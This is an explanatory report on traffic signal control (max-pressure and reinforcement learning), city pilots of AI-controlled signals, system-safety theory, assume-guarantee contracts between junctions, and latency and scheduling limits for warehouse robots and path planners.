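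More cars then arrive, which makes the blocked movement look even more urgent. The count on the full road ahead stops at 10, so it can't keep growing until it cancels the pressure from behind, as it would if the road had unlimited space. Meanwhile both queues lengthen, and either may reach the junction behind it and block that one too. If the full roads form a loop, no junction in the loop can clear until the next one does, which is the same deadlock that stops robots under zone control.

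Gregoire and colleagues solved part of the problem by rescaling the pressures so that every full road counts as 1 and every empty road as 0. No road can then push traffic into a full one. Their formula treats all cars alike on quiet roads and raises the pressure steeply as a road fills up. Dividing each queue by the road's capacity would also give full roads a pressure of 1, but a car on a short street would then count for much more than one on a long street, even in light traffic. They proved that a junction using their formula never wastes a green light while some car could move. Nobody has established maximum stability for this form of the method on roads with limited space.

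A position-weighted version by Li and Jabari (2019) does have such a proof. This version gives more weight to cars near the stop line and to congestion near the entrance of the road ahead. The proof assumes limited space on roads inside the network but allows unlimited queues on the roads leading into it. In practice, those queues would form on streets just outside the controlled area.

A correct count for a whole road can still miss a blocked lane. In one of the review's simulations, the first car in a turning queue was waiting to enter a jammed lane while the lanes beside it had space. The average across the lanes made the road ahead look clear, so the signal phase kept a high pressure even though that car was blocking the queue.

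Al Asif and colleagues also compared six versions of max-pressure on a simulated grid of 64 junctions. The position-weighted version usually gave the lowest delay, but it needed the most data. How often the controller updated its choice also had a large effect, and the best interval differed between versions, so a poorly chosen interval could make a good version look bad. There have been few field tests. In one, a version based on travel times cut travel times by 4% compared with an optimised fixed-time plan. Another version, tested at seven junctions in India and Indonesia, generally reduced delays compared with fixed-time control, but it ignored congestion on the road ahead, which the proof requires the controller to take into account.

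### What reinforcement learning changes

A reinforcement learning controller replaces the max-pressure formula with a policy learned from practice, usually in a simulator. At each step, it receives data such as the queue in each lane and the current phase. It then chooses a phase and receives a reward, such as a penalty for every second vehicles wait.

The controller can use patterns that max-pressure leaves out. For example, it might hold a green light for a group of cars about to arrive from the previous junction. But the stability proof no longer applies. The policy also depends on the traffic the simulator produced and what the designers chose to reward.

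*Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a separate controller for each of seven junctions on a simulated version of a real road. Controllers for junctions with up to four phases needed about 300 training runs of 30 simulated minutes each, or 150 hours of simulated traffic, and those for junctions with seven or eight phases needed two to three times as many. At the evening peak, travel times in the busier direction were about the same as with the actuated timings used on the real road, while travel times in the other direction were 24% lower. The existing timings already favoured the busier direction, so learning helped most in the direction engineers had given less priority. The study also tested traffic 5% above and 10% below the measured level, which is a narrow range for a road affected by accidents and football matches.

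*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* found that learned control reduced average delay by 11–32%, depending on the traffic movement, compared with optimised actuated control. The study used the full eight-phase structure that real controllers use, but only in a simulation of one junction. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* based its simulation on hourly vehicle counts and the layout of a real junction in Kuwait. The study didn't compare the simulated queues and delays with those on the street, which would have required data and approval from the traffic authority.

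Some newer controllers use language models. *Traffic-R1* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model in a simulator, using reinforcement learning and expert guidance. According to the paper, the model can work on new road networks without further training and is small enough to run on a phone chip. A model that transfers this well would avoid months of training for each new site, but the city would still have to test it there.

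Cities have begun to report results from signals that they describe as AI-controlled:

| Place | Reported result |
|---|---|
| San Anselmo, California | About 30% less time in traffic at one junction |
| Israel | 25 seconds saved per vehicle on average at 25 sampled junctions |
| Chaoyang district, Beijing | At least 15% less delay on average at main junctions |
| Haidian district, Beijing | Speeds about 21% higher at 13 junctions |

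The Californian figure comes from the US Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026), which describes a live pilot. The Israeli figure comes from the state road company that runs the signals, according to Globes' *The solution for Israel's jammed roads*. The Chaoyang system has controlled 62 junctions since June 2026 and releases traffic in batches to avoid filling the next road, according to Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026). In Haidian, the software can lengthen a green light by up to 15 seconds instead of keeping the same timings all day, according to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026).

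These results are weaker evidence for learned control than they look. "AI" could mean that cameras recognise the vehicles while a conventional formula sets the lights, and the Israeli and Beijing accounts don't mention reinforcement learning. A gain over fixed timings may also come simply from responding to traffic, which actuated signals already do. Reinforcement learning does, however, set variable speed limits on part of the I-24 motorway in Tennessee.

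### Tees Valley and Gurugram

Tees Valley, in north-east England, has installed an adaptive system called FUSION at 57 sites. Tees Valley Combined Authority's *More Than Six Months Of Waits Slashed On Tees Valley Roads* (2026) reports that FUSION saved 5,000 hours of travel time in a year at six monitored sites. The junction of the A174 and Thornaby Road accounts for 2,780 of those hours. The announcement gives no figures for the other 51 sites and doesn't explain how the authority estimated what the delay would have been without FUSION.

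Tees Valley Combined Authority's earlier announcement, *Cutting-Edge Technology Set To Slash Wait Times And Boost Bus Reliability* (2025), put the saving at the junction of the A66 and A135 at up to 300 hours, based on 500,000 journeys a year, or about two seconds per journey. It also says that average daily delay there fell by almost a third. If both figures describe the same journeys, the average delay before FUSION was only six or seven seconds. That is very little for a junction the authority calls busy, and 500,000 journeys a year is also low, at fewer than 1,400 a day. The figures may well cover different sets of journeys. Neither announcement explains the calculation, though the later one links to a full report on the project.

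The region also introduced a digital twin of its road network in 2025. Aimsun's *Award-winning Digital Twin Cuts Delays and Improves Bus Reliability for Tees Valley* explains that this separate system detects disruption and triggers measures such as pre-approved signal plans at key junctions. If the twin was active at any of the six sites, some of the 5,000 hours may be due to it rather than to FUSION. A trial in Hampshire suggests a more modest benefit from FUSION. Intertraffic reports that FUSION cut journey times there by 3–14% and did better than SCOOT, which is harder to beat than a fixed plan.

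In Gurugram, a city near Delhi, the development authority is upgrading 111 junctions with adaptive signals for 125 million rupees. Hindustan Times' *Gurugram smart signals struggle in rush hours, cops switch to manual mode* reports that police often switch off the automatic timing at busy junctions. One officer said the system works in steady afternoon traffic but struggles at rush hour, when police take over to prevent queues a kilometre long. Motorcycles squeezing through gaps, sudden lane changes and queues from other junctions all cause problems for the system.

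The cameras' short range may explain part of this. An official told Hindustan Times that they detect vehicles within 20–30 metres, enough for three or four queuing cars in each lane. A controller that relies on them can't distinguish a queue of five cars from one a kilometre long. Max-pressure has the same problem when a road is full, because the count stops rising while the queue keeps growing. The Israeli cameras measure queues up to 100 metres from the junction, and a police officer can see farther.

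A better camera might not be enough. If more vehicles arrive than the junctions can carry, neither a control policy nor the police can keep the queues from growing. But an officer can still stop cars from entering a full junction and choose which queue waits. The senior officer quoted by the newspaper said there are no specific protocols for this. When officers frequently override the signals without a protocol, both the signals and the police are hard to evaluate, because nobody can tell which of them made traffic better or worse that evening.

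The two accounts can't show which system is better. The Tees Valley announcements give the hours saved but not how they were calculated, and the Gurugram evidence comes from a week of reporters' checks and interviews, with no measurements of delay. Officials at the Gurugram authority said all 111 junctions were working. One said the aim was no manual intervention but acknowledged that periodic breakdowns can stop the system from detecting traffic. Drivers in Gurugram need automatic control most at rush hour, but police regularly replace it then at some junctions, so for now any claim about it should exclude those junctions at that time.

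### Who waits when average delay falls

Average delay can fall while some people wait much longer. Suppose a controller gives more green time to a main road, where 1,000 drivers an hour save 10 seconds each. On the side street, 100 drivers each wait an extra 60 seconds, and 50 pedestrians each wait an extra 40. Drivers on the main road save 10,000 seconds in total and the others lose 8,000, so the average delay falls by just under two seconds per person. A report that counts only vehicles would show a fall of almost four seconds, because it would leave out the pedestrians' extra 2,000 seconds.

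In an extreme case under max-pressure, a single car on a side street may have to wait as long as the main road has a higher pressure, because that car has a weight of at most 1. The stability theorem doesn't prevent this, because one car is not a growing queue. Some later versions make the weight rise with the time the first car in the queue has spent in the network, or require the controller to serve each phase within a set period. However, one version that gives every phase a turn in a repeating cycle is provably stable only for a smaller range of demand.

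Pedestrians are easy to leave out because many detectors register only vehicles. *A Max Pressure Algorithm for Traffic Signals Considering Pedestrian Queues* (2024) includes people waiting to cross in the rule and proves that the queues remain stable under certain conditions. The proof adds the squares of the vehicle queues to the squares of the pedestrian queues multiplied by a factor, λ. The right value for such a factor can't be derived mathematically, because it expresses how much a pedestrian's minute is worth compared with a driver's. Mirjalili (2026), in *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you*, gives the example of a junction near a school at 8:30 in the morning, where cars, a bus full of children, a cyclist and pupils on foot are all waiting. He argues that cities should decide on their public goals before they choose the technology. A controller rewarded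 for moving vehicles would count the full bus the same as a car with only a driver.

The city can measure these effects if it plans to. *Before and After-Implementation Studies of Advanced Signal Control Technologies in Florida* set out to compare adaptive signals with the timetabled plans they replaced, and its data included queues on major and minor streets, delay at junctions and crash records. The Tees Valley announcements report drivers' time but give no separate figures for side streets or pedestrians. Harm could also occur further along the road. An engineer at the Israeli road company told Globes that saving a driver 30 seconds at one junction achieves nothing if the driver loses them at the next.

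These timing choices mostly affect how long people wait. They don't create a direct danger of collision, because a separate device, the conflict monitor, prevents crossing streams from getting green together. Delay is more serious for an ambulance. Max-pressure counts it as one vehicle, so cities need a separate rule, pre-emption, that gives its approach a green light and makes everyone else wait. Pre-emption works only if the cars ahead of the ambulance have somewhere to go. On a full road, the ambulance can have a green light and still be unable to move, whether the queue came from a badly timed signal, a navigation app or a stalled robotaxi.

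## Why safe parts do not add up to a safe system

When an ambulance is stuck at a green light, the signal controller, the navigation app and every car around it may all be working as designed. Engineers who tested each of these separately would find nothing wrong. They would have to examine how the parts work together, which is much harder because there are too many combinations to list, the parts affect one another, some of them keep learning, and nobody has written down everything the whole system should do.

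### Too many arrangements to check

Ten distinct robots can stand on 100 cells in 100 × 99 × … × 91 ways, or about 6.3 × 10¹⁹. A computer that checked a billion arrangements per second would need about 2,000 years to check them all. Position is only part of a robot's state. If each robot can also face in four directions, the number of arrangements is about a million times larger.

Engineers can reduce the number of arrangements to check by ignoring differences that don't matter. If the robots are interchangeable, swapping two of them changes nothing. That leaves about 1.7 × 10¹³ arrangements, which the same computer could check in under five hours. But a robot with worn brakes isn't interchangeable with a new one, and a check that treats them alike will miss a collision that happens only when the robot with worn brakes is behind.

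Dividing the floor into zones reduces the checking even more. Five robots in one half of the floor have about 250 million arrangements, so the computer could check both halves in half a second. This works only if no robot crosses between the halves. If robots cross, the engineers need a rule for crossings and have to check that rule too.

Abstraction replaces exact values with coarser ones. Kim (2019), in *Constructive Formal Control Synthesis through Abstraction and Decomposition*, used it to compute a controller that keeps every stretch of a modelled city street less than 80% full. The computation took 2.5 minutes for 12 stretches and 4.3 hours for 15, so each extra stretch multiplied the time by almost five. At that rate, 20 stretches would take more than a year. A compressed format cut the storage for the 12-stretch controller from 1.2 terabytes to 0.9 megabytes, but the computing time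 still grew exponentially.

Abstraction works better when traffic behaves regularly. In the model that Coogan, Aydin Gol and colleagues (2014) used in *Traffic Network Control from Temporal Logic Specifications*, adding cars to one road always pushes the number on another road in the same direction. The software can therefore check only the two ends of a range of values. The result depends on how accurate the model is, and a real street where drivers change lanes or turn back may not be so regular.

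*Compositional Synthesis of Symbolic Models for Networks of Switched Systems* (2019) combines abstraction with separation. It models a ring road with 25 traffic signals, which have 2²⁵, or about 34 million, combinations of red and green at each step. Its method builds controllers piece by piece to keep every road cell below 30 vehicles and no signal red for more than two steps in a row. But the road's 25 links are identical, and each controller relies on assumptions about its neighbours.

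The arguments for PIBT and max-pressure cover every arrangement at once, so they don't require counting arrangements, but they also depend on assumptions, such as that robots never stall and that queues take up no space.

### Accidents without a broken part

NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 even though every part met its requirements, according to *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009). The landing legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded during the descent, which was normal for that design. The software treated the signal as proof of landing, as its engineers had intended, and shut down the engines. A backup copy of the software would have shut them down too.

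Kim describes a milder case from San Jose, California. A ramp meter, a signal that limits the rate at which cars join a motorway, let fewer cars through when the motorway was busy. The queue on the ramp could then reach back to a nearby junction, whose own signal was still sending cars towards the ramp. The state controls ramp meters and cities control local junctions, so neither authority was responsible for how the two signals worked together. Su and colleagues found that delay at the junction fell when the length of its green lights depended on the number of cars on the ramp.

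The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such accidents after the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The theory rests on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't follow. Tight coupling means there is so little slack that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, defines a normal accident as one in which everyone tries hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and set off a cascade. He considers such accidents unavoidable in systems that have both properties. He proposes dividing a system into modules so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the rest.

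Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers objected that some organisations, which they called high-reliability organisations, run dangerous technology of this kind with very few accidents. Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* gives their examples as US air traffic control, flight operations on nuclear aircraft carriers and a Californian electricity grid that included a nuclear plant. The researchers credited habits such as paying constant attention to small failures and letting experienced front-line staff make decisions in a crisis. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) argues that in high-risk uses of AI, the people and the AI system together must work as a high-reliability organisation.

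Leveson and colleagues criticise both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, but no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which he rated much lower, has a long history of accidents. He also assumed that accidents begin with failures, but the Mars lander accident did not. Against the high-reliability researchers, Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the sky into sectors, limited the handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. The organisations those researchers studied also had stable technology, and for many of them safety was the main purpose. A warehouse operator that updates its software often and competes on delivery times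 has neither advantage.

This criticism is convincing, and it makes coupling a design choice. Zone control in a warehouse, for example, adds slack but reduces throughput. Coupling can also change during the day. Sudden braking that may affect nobody at night can hold up a whole street at rush hour, so a safe trial in light traffic is weak evidence that a system will be safe at rush hour.

Slack also determines whether a local decision to stop is safe. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, and Leveson and colleagues point out that this is almost always safe because there is little other traffic. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. Similarly, a robot may be able to stop harmlessly on an open floor but not just beyond a blind corner.

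Centralising all decisions doesn't remove the problem. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a trade-off in Perrow's theory: centralising a system makes it simpler but more tightly coupled, and decentralising it does the opposite. Max-pressure, for example, avoids SCOOT's dependence on a central system, but traffic flow across the city then depends on many separate decisions.

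### Controllers that adapt to one another

A test of a learned controller is valid only for surroundings like those in the test. If those surroundings include other learned controllers, a change in their behavior can make the result out of date, even if nobody has changed the controller that passed.

Suppose two junctions, A and B, are on the same road. A can release its cars early or late in the signal cycle, and B can give them a green light early or late. Cars wait 5 seconds at B if the timings match and 35 if they don't. Today A is early and B is late. Overnight, engineers retrain both controllers on the day's records and reward them for shorter waits. A's controller switches to late to match B, and B's switches to early to match A. Each new controller achieves a 5-second wait when tested against the other junction's recorded behaviour. But in the morning A is late and B is early, so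 cars still wait 35 seconds. If the engineers repeat this every night, the timings will never match.

Both tests were accurate, but each used the old version of the neighbouring controller, which had been replaced by morning. The simplest remedy is to retrain one controller at a time. If only A switches, the timings match, and B has no reason to change the following night. The engineers could also train both controllers in one simulator, test them together and freeze them before installation. But frozen controllers can't learn from roadworks or a new housing estate, and the engineers have to repeat the joint test whenever they replace one.

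Taking turns doesn't help if the goals conflict. Suppose a city wants to keep through traffic off two residential streets but can hold a long red light on only one at a time. A navigation service sends drivers down whichever street is quicker. The city moves the long red to the busy street, the service moves the drivers to the other, and the cycle repeats. Better training won't end the cycle, because one side always gains by changing. To end it, the city and the service would have to agree on how much traffic each street should carry.

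These invented examples don't show how often adaptation causes trouble in practice. The risk is probably easier to manage in a warehouse, where one operator can freeze or retrain everything together. In a city, road authorities, navigation companies and robotaxi operators can all update their software on different schedules, and engineers can't stop drivers from learning too.

### Requirements that leave something out

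*Trustworthy AI for Intelligent Traffic Systems (ITS)*, a white paper that the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS produced with Huawei after a July 2021 round table, explains why the written requirements for a city traffic system are likely to be incomplete. Its main example is a system in which cameras monitor many junctions, machine-learning software recognises vehicles and forecasts traffic, and an optimiser adjusts the signals across the city.

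The first difficulty is deciding where this system ends. Its components are cameras, software and signals, but a new signal plan also affects ambulances, buses and nearby motorways, and may change how people plan their journeys. If the requirements cover only delay at the controlled junctions, the software can meet them by keeping queues on the streets just outside.

The white paper distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, as in how many cars will arrive in the next minute. Epistemic uncertainty comes from imprecise knowledge, for example when a forecasting model was trained on data from too few snowy days, and more data can reduce it. Ontological uncertainty means being unaware that something matters. Engineers can estimate the effects of chance and missing data, but not the effect of a factor they have never thought of.

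People also have expectations that they never state precisely. The white paper calls the difference between these expectations and the technical requirements the semantic gap. Machine learning can widen this gap because developers often use it for tasks they can't describe exactly, such as recognising a cyclist in a camera image. But they still need a description of what counts as correct to show that the result is dependable.

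Britain's smart motorways use variable speed limits and open the hard shoulder to traffic. Engineers analysed the hazards with established methods, and a trial showed an overall improvement in safety, but the government later paused the rollout because of remaining safety problems. According to the white paper, the original deployment hadn't fully considered how changes to the design would affect safety, including the distance between emergency refuges and the time it took to respond to a breakdown in a live lane.

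Fraunhofer IKS recommends repeatedly showing the system's behaviour to the people it affects, including emergency services and residents, and refining the requirements each time. It also recommends monitoring the system in use and keeping people in control of it. These measures are the best available response, but they can't show that the requirements are complete, so some omissions will be discovered only after they have caused harm.

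Later work has addressed part of the problem for road vehicles. A Fraunhofer IKS presentation (2022) contrasts two standards. ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, while ISO 21448 deals with cases where nothing has broken but the intended function is inadequate. Engineers who follow only ISO 26262 could fail to anticipate an accident like the Mars lander's. Fraunhofer IKS's *New approach to managing the safety of automated driving systems* introduces a white paper by Simon Burton and John McDermid on complexity and uncertainty in the safety and regulation of automated driving. Neither the standards nor the white paper was written for warehouses or city traffic signals.

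### Contracts between neighbouring junctions

An assume-guarantee contract states how a component will behave if its surroundings meet specified conditions. Engineers can check each component against its contract and then determine whether the contracts are compatible.

Suppose junctions A and B are at opposite ends of a two-way street, and each gives both directions of the street a green light at the same time. If a surge of cars from B makes A's controller lengthen that green light, more cars also leave A towards B. Engineers therefore give both junctions the same contract: if no more than 12 cars a minute arrive from the other junction, no more than 12 a minute will leave for it. They check each junction separately, with a limit on traffic from the side streets, and both pass.

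These two promises don't guarantee that the flows stay below 12. If each junction sends 20 cars a minute, neither has broken its contract, because neither contract's condition is met. Kim compares this circular dependency to the chicken-and-egg problem. A one-way street from A to B would avoid it, because the limit on traffic entering A would guarantee the limit on A's outflow, which would then meet B's condition.

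When parts rely on each other's guarantees, timing can keep the reasoning from being circular. *Controller Synthesis of Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic Tasks for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) distinguishes weak satisfaction of a contract, where the guarantee lasts at least as long as the assumption has held, from strong satisfaction, where it lasts a little longer. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) shows that weak satisfaction is enough for one-way chains but generally not for feedback loops.

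In the example, suppose the guarantee lasts one minute longer than the assumption, and both flows are below 12 in the first minute. Both must then be below 12 in the second minute, therefore also in the third, and so on. The driving time between the junctions could provide this margin, since a surge leaving A can't lengthen the green at B until it reaches B. The margin could disappear if B's controller reacted to a message about the surge before the cars arrived.

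The limits in a contract can also depend on each other. Kim modelled two neighbouring motorway sections in five-minute steps. If d vehicles are ready to move on from the upstream section, the downstream section must have room for at least 10 − 0.2d vehicles. If the downstream section has room for only 10 − s vehicles, the upstream section must have no more than 4 + 0.9s vehicles ready to move on.

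When demand is at its highest possible value, 10 vehicles, the downstream section has room for at least 8. The shortfall is therefore at most 2, which limits demand to 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.8. Repeating the calculation lowers the demand limit to 5.04, then 4.91, and it settles at about 4.88 vehicles, with room for about 9.02 downstream. The limits settle because a change in demand shrinks to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 of its size each time round the loop. If that factor were above 1, the limits would get looser with each round. Kim's guarantee also assumes lightly filled roads at the start and limited traffic from the ramps, and the limits need to hold only once in any three consecutive steps.

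Contracts also save work when something changes. *Compositional and contract-based verification for autonomous driving on road networks* uses them to build a library of individually checked road models, so engineers can add a new road layout without rechecking the whole library.

Another weakness in the contracts for A and B is that both junctions can meet them while traffic is at a standstill. Suppose a lorry breaks down just beyond B, and cars arriving from A can't get through. A keeps sending 12 cars a minute, as its contract allows. If the street has room for 40 more cars, it fills in just over three minutes and the queue reaches A. Eventually nothing moves in either direction, but both junctions still meet their contracts because both flows are zero.

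A useful contract therefore has to require progress as well as limit flow. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) does this for a vehicle and a supervisor that sets its speed. To keep a safe distance, the commanded speed must be no more than

(distance ahead − safety distance) ÷ time step − tracking error.

With 12 m ahead, a safety distance of 2 m, a one-second step and a tracking error of 0.5 m/s, the limit is 9.5 m/s. The supervisor must also repeatedly allow the vehicle to move at a set minimum speed, so it can't keep the vehicle stopped forever. The method uses the contracts for the whole system and the vehicle to calculate what the supervisor must guarantee. This automates part of the step from system requirements to component requirements, which Fraunhofer IKS listed as an open challenge. But it can't supply an expectation missing from the system's contract, such as a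 clear path for ambulances.

Traffic can move through the two junctions only if there is room ahead. *Compositional Controller Synthesis for Vehicular Traffic Networks* warns that separately designed controllers can violate the requirements for the whole network when engineers simply connect them. Its contracts cover both the traffic that one part sends and the room that the next part has for it. B can guarantee room only if the road beyond has room, so each guarantee depends on the next until the edge of the network, where the engineers have to assume that traffic can leave. If the lorry closes the last exit, that assumption fails and the guarantees that depend on it no longer apply. The minute-by-minute argument also cannot rule out deadlock in a loop of full roads, because it has to start from a minute in which there is room.

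Kim responds by letting contracts change with conditions. Engineers prepare sets of promises for different levels of traffic, and a coordinator switches between them only when the new promises are consistent and the handover is safe. One set could require A to stop sending cars towards B when B reports that its exit is blocked. In the lorry example, the street would fill in a little over three minutes, so the report would have to reach A and A's signal would have to change within that time.

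## Deciding in time

When a lorry blocks the exit from a junction, the signals upstream may have a few minutes to react before the street fills. A moving robot has a fraction of a second to react to something in its path. In both cases, the right decision can still cause harm if it comes too late.

### How delay lengthens a stop

During a delay of t seconds, a robot moving at speed v travels v × t metres before its brakes take effect. If it then slows at a steady rate a, it needs v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it travels another v²/(2a) metres. Adding the two parts gives

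stopping distance = v × t + v²/(2a).

A robot moving at 2 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 2²/2 = 2 m to stop once it starts braking. A delay of 0.2 seconds before braking adds 0.4 m, for a total of 2.4 m, and a delay of 0.5 seconds adds 1.0 m, for a total of 3.0 m.

Suppose a box falls from a shelf and lands 2.4 m ahead of the robot. With the shorter delay, the robot stops just as it reaches the box. With the longer delay, the same decision to brake takes effect only 1.4 m from the box, and the robot hits it at about 1.1 m/s. For a car at 50 km/h, every extra tenth of a second of delay adds 1.4 m to the stopping distance.

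The formula also gives a speed limit. A robot that can see only 2.4 m ahead and has a delay of 0.5 seconds must drive at no more than about 1.7 m/s. An operator who moves the control software to a slower computer may therefore have to lower the speed limit, even though the robot itself is unchanged.

### Where the delay comes from

The delay runs from the moment the box lands to the moment the brakes take effect. Engineers divide it into stages and give each stage a share, which they call a latency budget. An invented budget for a delay of 200 milliseconds might look like this:

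| Stage | What takes the time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The camera takes 20 pictures a second, so the box may wait for the next one | 50 ms |
| Transmission | The picture travels over the wireless network | 20 ms |
| Queueing | The picture waits while the processor finishes other work | 30 ms |
| Computation | The software finds the box and decides to brake | 60 ms |
| Actuation | The command reaches the motor and the brakes engage | 40 ms |

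Measuring the delay from when the picture reaches the computer leaves out the first 70 ms, in which the robot travels 14 cm. Queueing time is easy to underestimate because it depends on what else the computer is doing. If another program holds the processor for an extra 300 ms, the total delay rises to half a second and the stopping distance to 3.0 m, even though the braking software runs as fast as before.

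If the deadline is hard, the time budget has to cover the sum of the longest times each stage can take, because a single cause can slow several stages at once. For example, when many robots converge on one aisle, they send more messages and the planner has more conflicts to resolve, which can slow transmission, queueing and computation.

### Why average times mislead

Suppose a computation takes 20 ms in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 400 ms in the other one. The average is only 20.4 ms, but a robot that makes ten decisions a second has a slow one every 100 seconds on average, and a fleet of 198 such robots has about two every second.

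For a hard deadline, engineers need to know the worst-case execution time, the longest a computation can take on given hardware. They can estimate it by timing many runs of the program and adding a margin to the longest. If 10,000 independent runs all finish in time, the true rate of late runs could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At ten decisions a second, that would be one late decision every five or six minutes. The test also has to include the conditions that make the program slow, which the engineers may not know.

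The alternative is to calculate a limit from the program's code and a model of the hardware. This works well for short programs with a fixed number of steps on a simple processor. Modern hardware makes it difficult. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small fast memory, and has to wait much longer for data that isn't there. Another program can push the data out of the cache between one decision and the next. Programs on different cores of the same chip also compete for the main memory, so unrelated programs can slow each other down.

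Graphics chips, which run most large neural networks, make computing time even harder to predict. They split work into thousands of small calculations, often for several programs at once, and manufacturers don't fully document how the hardware schedules them. The chips may also slow down when they get hot. An engineer who has to assume the worst case at every step may calculate a maximum time that is too long to be useful for planning.

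A neural network of fixed size does roughly the same arithmetic for every input, so its running time should vary less between situations than a search's. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) gives each planner one second of processor time per step and notes that search-based planners struggle to find any workable plan in that time when robots are crowded. Its own planner uses a learned policy that runs on a graphics chip, and the paper rightly includes the chip's time in its reported time per step. But that figure is an average, which can't show how often a plan would arrive late.

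The learned controller that picks shelves in the Geekplus warehouse takes up to about 100 ms per choice, which would be too slow for braking, where computation must finish within 60 ms. The response time of a language model such as Traffic-R1 is harder to bound because the model generates its answer piece by piece, so longer answers take longer.

### Sharing a processor

Even when engineers know how long each program can take, they still have to work out how long each will wait for the others. Many real-time systems use fixed-priority scheduling, in which the processor always runs the most urgent task that is ready and interrupts any less urgent one. The response time of a task runs from the moment it is ready to the moment it finishes, including all interruptions. On a single processor, the longest response time R satisfies

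R = C + Σ ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ.

C is the task's own worst-case execution time. The sum covers every task j with higher priority, which runs once every Tⱼ milliseconds and takes up to Cⱼ. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number, so ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ is the number of times task j can interrupt. R is on both sides because a task that takes longer is interrupted more times. To solve the equation, engineers start with R = C on the right-hand side, substitute the result back in, and repeat until R stops changing.

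For example, a robot's computer runs an obstacle check that takes 20 ms every 50 ms. A planner with lower priority has a deadline of 100 ms. If the planner needs 40 ms of processor time, the calculation goes:

1. With R = 40, the check interrupts once, so R = 40 + 20 = 60.
2. With R = 60, it interrupts twice, so R = 40 + 2 × 20 = 80.
3. With R = 80, it still interrupts twice, so R stays at 80.

The planner finishes within 80 ms and meets its deadline. If it needs 70 ms, the same steps give 70 + 40 = 110 and then 70 + 60 = 130, where the value settles, so the planner misses its deadline by 30 ms.

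If the 70 ms planner also has to run every 100 ms, the equation describes only the first plan. The two tasks together need 110 ms of processor time in every 100 ms, so each plan starts further behind schedule than the one before, and the delay keeps growing beyond 130 ms.

Small changes can have large effects near the limit. A planner that needs 60 ms of processor time finishes in exactly 100 ms, but one that needs 61 ms finishes in 121 ms because it is still running when the obstacle check starts for the third time. Adding a millisecond of logging code to the planner could therefore make it miss its deadline.

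The equation also assumes that the planner never waits for a less urgent program. Programs often share data, such as the map of the floor, and lock it while they make changes. If a reporting program, the least important on the computer, can lock the map for 25 ms, engineers have to add those 25 ms to C. The 40 ms planner's response time then rises from 80 to 125 ms, so the planner misses its deadline.

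### Plans that improve while time remains

An anytime planner finds a usable plan quickly and then improves it until time runs out. If the processor is busy, the robots still get a plan on time, but it is less efficient. Only the first plan has a hard deadline, and engineers can choose a simple, fast method to produce it.

The League of Robot Runners, a programming competition sponsored by Amazon Robotics, has tested this idea on a large scale since 2023. Entrants write software that directs simulated robots. At each step, a robot can move forward, turn or wait, and the software has one second to plan. Chan, Chen and colleagues explain in *The League of Robot Runners* that if the software is late, the simulation continues and every robot waits for that step.

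*Scaling Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding to More Realistic Settings* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the program that won two of the three tracks in 2023. The problems included 10,000 robots on a floor of about 54,000 cells and 800 robots on only 819 cells. The program first uses PIBT, the fast one-step rule, to plan a short stretch for every robot, usually 10 to 20 steps. This took less than 250 ms with 10,000 robots and less than 20 ms with 800. The program then selects a group of robots, replans their paths and keeps the new paths if they are better. It works on many groups in parallel but checks the changes one at a time before adding them to the shared plan.

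More planning time didn't always help. On four of the problems, including the one with 10,000 robots, the improved plans at first moved fewer goods than PIBT alone. The program measured a plan by how long each robot would take to reach its goal, assuming clear traffic beyond the short stretch it had planned. As a result, it sent robots into areas that would soon be jammed. The team reduced the jams by changing how the planner weighted moves, to steer robots elsewhere, and on three problems by disabling some robots. On the most crowded floor, PIBT alone with these changes was still the best choice.

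The 2024/5 season drew 1,513 submissions from 50 teams, according to Chen (2026), in *[2nd CFP] League of Robot Runners, 2026 Edition!*. A team from HSE University in Russia won every category, as www1.ru's *Russian Scientists Win International Robotics Competition* (2025) reports. The organisers scheduled the 2026 results for 7 August. The archives of entries after 2024 were not yet public when Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues (2026) made the most recent comparison, in *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*. They re-ran the top two entries from the 2024 combined track, in which software both assigns tasks and plans paths, and compared them with a program written by AI coding agents. All three programs ran on the same hardware and had one second per step.

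| Robots | Steps | Tasks completed by the better 2024 entry | Tasks completed by the new program | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 687 | 737 | 7% |
| 200 | 600 | 1,219 | 1,357 | 11% |
| 400 | 800 | 2,384 | 2,648 | 11% |
| 700 | 1,000 | 2,611 | 2,790 | 7% |
| 800 | 2,000 | 3,151 | 4,253 | 35% |

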